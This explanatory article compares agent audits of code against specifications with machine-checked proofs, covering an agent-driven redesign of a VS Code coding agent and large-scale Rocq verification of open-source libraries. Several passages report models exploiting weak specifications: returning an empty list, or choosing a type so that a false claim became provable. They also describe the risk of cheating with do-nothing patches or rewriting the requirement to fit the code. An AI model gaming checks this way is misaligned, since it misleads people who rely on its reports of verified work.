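A test checks code only on the inputs it uses. Developers can also compare the code with its specification. In an *audit*, a person or an agent reads both and reports where they disagree. In a *formal proof*, the specification is a mathematical statement, and a program checks an argument that the code satisfies that statement for every input. One developer in 2026 relied on an agent's audits for a redesign that changed 189 files. In another project that year, Anthropic's Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

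### A redesign that no test could judge

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to AICode, a coding agent for the editor VS Code, with 717,725 lines of TypeScript. AICode's design depended on the panel that shows a model's reply staying open until the reply was complete, and closing the panel stopped the reply. Abenhaïm wanted the reply to continue, so that a user who reopened the panel would see everything written so far and then the live text, with nothing lost or repeated. This is difficult because new text keeps arriving while the panel starts up and replays the old text.

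AICode had many tests, which could detect regressions, but none covered the new behavior. Abenhaïm also considered the change too big for anyone to review line by line. The agent, AICode itself running GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in five phases:

1. **Ideate.** It studied the code and agreed on the scope with Abenhaïm.
2. **Specify.** It wrote a specification of changes to 110 files, which Abenhaïm skimmed.
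3. **Refine.** In each of 14 cycles, a fresh session compared the specification with the existing code and corrected it. The agent made about 85 corrections and found dependencies that raised the number of files to 160. The last cycle found nothing, so Abenhaïm froze the specification at 55 pages.
4. **Code.** The agent wrote the code in under two and a half hours. Another session then fixed the compiler errors and failing unit tests.
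5. **Verify.** In each of 17 cycles, the agent compared the code with the frozen specification and corrected the code. Abenhaïm stopped after two cycles in a row found nothing.

Freezing the specification matters because an agent that can edit both documents can settle a disagreement by changing the requirement to match the code.

Nobody ran the program until the 17th audit was over. It then behaved as specified, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The work took three days and cost $2,430.

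### Do the audits converge?

The 17 audits led to 116 corrections, in this order:

```
10  12  9  21  2  7  8  13  6  3  3  4  4  4  10  0  0
```

The count started near ten, peaked at 21 in the fourth audit and dropped to two in the fifth. It then rose to 13, fell to three or four for five audits, rose to ten, and was zero in the last two.

The general decline in corrections looks real. The first four audits averaged 13, the next five about seven, and the five after that fewer than four. But the counts don't seem to approach zero gradually at the end, and a low count was sometimes misleading. The fifth audit found two faults, and the next three found 28. Earlier corrections may have introduced some of those 28, but Abenhaïm's table doesn't separate such faults from those in the original code.

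The number of corrections per refinement cycle did not decline until the last cycle. The first five cycles made about five corrections each, and the four before the last made between seven and eleven each. The last cycle made none, and Abenhaïm then froze the specification. Five of the 14 counts are estimates because some records were lost. The finished change touched 189 files instead of the planned 160, so the specification had probably still missed some dependencies.

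Two clean audits are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose three faults remained, and each audit had a 20% chance of noticing each one. Both audits would find nothing about 26% of the time (0.8^6). This assumes that the audits are independent, but the same model did them all, and a fault it consistently misreads could survive any number of audits. The thirty clean sessions mostly rule out bugs that appear in more than about one session in ten, but the main danger in this change was faults that depend on exact timing, which can be much rarer.

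The audits also couldn't show whether the specification described what Abenhaïm wanted. Abenhaïm revised one minor interface decision after release. If the specification had contained a serious misunderstanding, the code would have been checked against that misunderstanding in all 17 audits.

This is also a single case, reported by the person who did the work, whose company makes the agent. It included no comparison run with fewer audits or without the refinement. The agent's system prompt contained about 250,000 characters of rules, many written after earlier failures, so another agent might do worse with the same procedure. Abenhaïm published more than 1,500 pages of logs, but the code is closed. The case is good evidence that an agent can make a change of this size without a person reading the code, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent would succeed.

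A developer who wants to try an audit on the photo app could start with this prompt in a fresh session:

```
Compare the code in `photos/` with `openspec/specs/photos/spec.md`.
Don't change either.
For each requirement, name the code that implements it. If the code
can break the requirement, give an input or a sequence of actions
that does so.
Also list any behavior that no requirement asks for.
```

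Asking the agent for an input that triggers each reported deviation lets the developer turn the finding into a test, so the agent's opinion is no longer the only evidence. The developer can also plant about ten deviations from the specification in a copy of the code and have the agent audit that copy first. A clean report on the real code is good evidence that it follows the specification if the agent found nine of the planted deviations, but not if it found only three.

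### What a proof checker does

In languages such as Rocq and Lean, a person or an agent can write a program, a claim about it, and a proof of the claim. A *proof checker* accepts the proof only if every step follows, by a fixed set of rules, from definitions, axioms or results already proved. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof checking suits language models well because if they write an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the agent tries again.

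So nobody has to read the proof, but somebody does have to read the claim. Suppose a developer specifies a sorting function by saying only that its output is in order. This Lean code meets the specification:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem output_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function is useless because it ignores its input and returns an empty list. The proof is still valid, because the theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a later one, and that is true of an empty list.

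The specification also has to say that the elements are the same, and this is easy to get slightly wrong. The table shows what `mySort` could return for the list [3, 1, 3] under four specifications:

| The specification requires | A wrong output that it permits |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| It is in order and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It is in order, and each number in either list is also in the other | [1, 3] |
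| It is in order, and each number occurs as often as in the input | None |

*Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the complete version: for every list, the output must be sorted and must be a permutation of the input. In Lean it could be:

```lean
theorem sorts_correctly (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (mySort xs).Perm xs
```

For the empty-list function this has no proof, because it is false.

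Incomplete specifications like these occur in real work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) contains one for a program that sorts the elements at even and odd positions of a list separately. The specification was derived from the code instead of the program's purpose. It requires only that the output be as long as the input, so a program that returned the list unchanged would satisfy it.

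In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a model exploited a subtler mistake. The function was meant to sort a list and remove duplicates, and its specification did mention the elements. In words, it required the output to be sorted and this to hold for every number *x*:

```
x is in the output   if and only if
x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output
```

If the output is empty, both sides are false for every *x*, so the condition holds. The model returned an empty list and the checker accepted its proof. Running the function once on [5, 3, 5] would have exposed the problem.

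A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions can never hold. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false claim became provable. The paper also cites an agent that formalized graduate-level mathematics. Of its statements, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but these figures come from other researchers.

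### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem involving 123 libraries. Writing a good formal specification for each library would have taken a great deal of expert work, and the project mostly avoided this by reusing the libraries' *fuzz harnesses*. A fuzz harness is a short function that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to a library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses on random inputs to look for crashes.

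Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned these tests into theorems:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that make the program crash if it uses memory wrongly.
2. Other software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. It states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions.
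3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that instead.

Claude could cheat at the last step, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalized patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for audit.

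Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. No amount of testing could replace such a proof, because the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The proofs total 180 million lines, and a single proof typically has about 600,000 (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

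Most of these theorems cover only crashes and memory errors, which is much less than full correctness. Some harnesses also check, for example, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and the proof then covers that too. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

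### Twenty person-years for seL4

The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C that took roughly two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The seL4 team had to write a specification and then prove that the code implements it exactly. Proving that a library doesn't crash in one harness is much easier, so comparing the two projects doesn't measure how much faster verification has become.

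A closer comparison is xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it with Claude Code in 102 days. Even if both had worked on nothing else, that is little more than half a person-year. They found 11 bugs in xv6 along the way. (Zeldovich is also one of the authors of Anthropic's announcement.)

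Their main theorem means, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This has the same weakness as the sorting theorem, because a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this and point out that anyone can run xv6 and see the output. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process reading another's data, so it isn't equivalent to seL4's.

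The agents wrote the 1.6 million lines of proofs, but they didn't replace the experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. In Luu's Zstd experiment, by contrast, simply naming a proof tool in the prompt didn't help.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof based on a fuzz harness covers only the way that harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. Its harness reads once, and a proof that this never crashes would be valid. But a program might read 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then ask for 40 more when only 24 are left. The library compares the request with the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes left, so it copies all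 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end.

The gap may be large in practice. In 29 of the verified libraries, the fuzz harnesses call an average of 22.1% of each library's functions. The figure is 58% for zlib, 30% for Zstd and 6.5% for cJSON, a JSON parser.

Lim and colleagues had agents write broader harnesses for the same 29 libraries. These work rather like the photo app's test of mixed sessions. The input bytes select a sequence of operations, and the harness skips any that the library's rules forbid, such as reading from a closed stream. The harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and the researchers found new bugs just by running them as tests. Proving them is harder and has not yet been done. The agent would need to find an *invariant*, a condition that stays true after every permitted operation. In the small library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the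 end of the data.

The proofs also depend on the models of the processor and of Linux. Proving facts about the compiled program avoids a common source of error, because no language model has to describe the source code in another language. Tolmach and Klaus report, for example, that when researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database, it returned essentially the model from the research paper on Etcd's underlying algorithm. That model had little to do with the actual code.

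But most people don't use the compiled programs in the project. They run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different C library, as Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip's team has published a first proof for an x86 program, but the proof assumes one specific processor. Repairs to a library's source code still benefit everyone, but the project's theorems don't apply to the compiled programs most people use.

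A program with verified parts can still fail in its unverified code. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a crash in lean-zip, a library with proofs for its compression and decompression code. A 156-byte file was labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program tried to reserve that much memory. The fault was in the unverified code that reads the archive's headers.

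### Choosing between an audit and a proof

| | Agent's audit | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Ordinary language | Formal statement |
| Who or what decides | A language model | A proof checker |
| Meaning of a clean result | The model found no more deviations | The statement holds for every input it covers |
| Reported effort | Three days and $2,430 for 189 files | 102 days for two experts and a kernel of 6,657 lines |
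| Left to people | Whether the specification is right, and when to stop | Whether the statement is right and covers real use, and whether the models match real machines |

The effort figures come from such different tasks that they show only roughly how much work an audit or a proof takes. An audit is clearly easier to start, because it can use a specification the project already has.

For the photo app, the best candidate for a proof is the code that decodes uploaded images, because it receives files from strangers, a memory error there could be serious, and "never crashes" is easy to state formally. It is better to prove this code in a widely used library than in the app itself, since every user of the library benefits. An audit suits a change such as adding photo sharing, which affects many files and has a specification in prose. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*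 that code close to the user, such as an interface, often has no mathematical definition of correct behavior, so a proof can cover only some of its properties.

People also have to keep control of the formal specification. When Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, verified parts of another compression library, agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people decided on the models and specifications. A developer who can't write Rocq or Lean can still check a specification in several ways:

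- Ask the agent to explain each condition in ordinary language, with an example that violates it.
- Try to satisfy it with a bad program, such as one that returns nothing or returns its input unchanged.
- Have the agent give at least one realistic input that meets all the assumptions.
- Run the verified program on a few ordinary inputs.

Keles also recommends always naming the proven properties instead of calling software "formally verified". For one of the 123 libraries, an accurate description would be "this harness can't crash on inputs under 64 MB when compiled for RISC-V". A developer can compare that with how the app calls the library.
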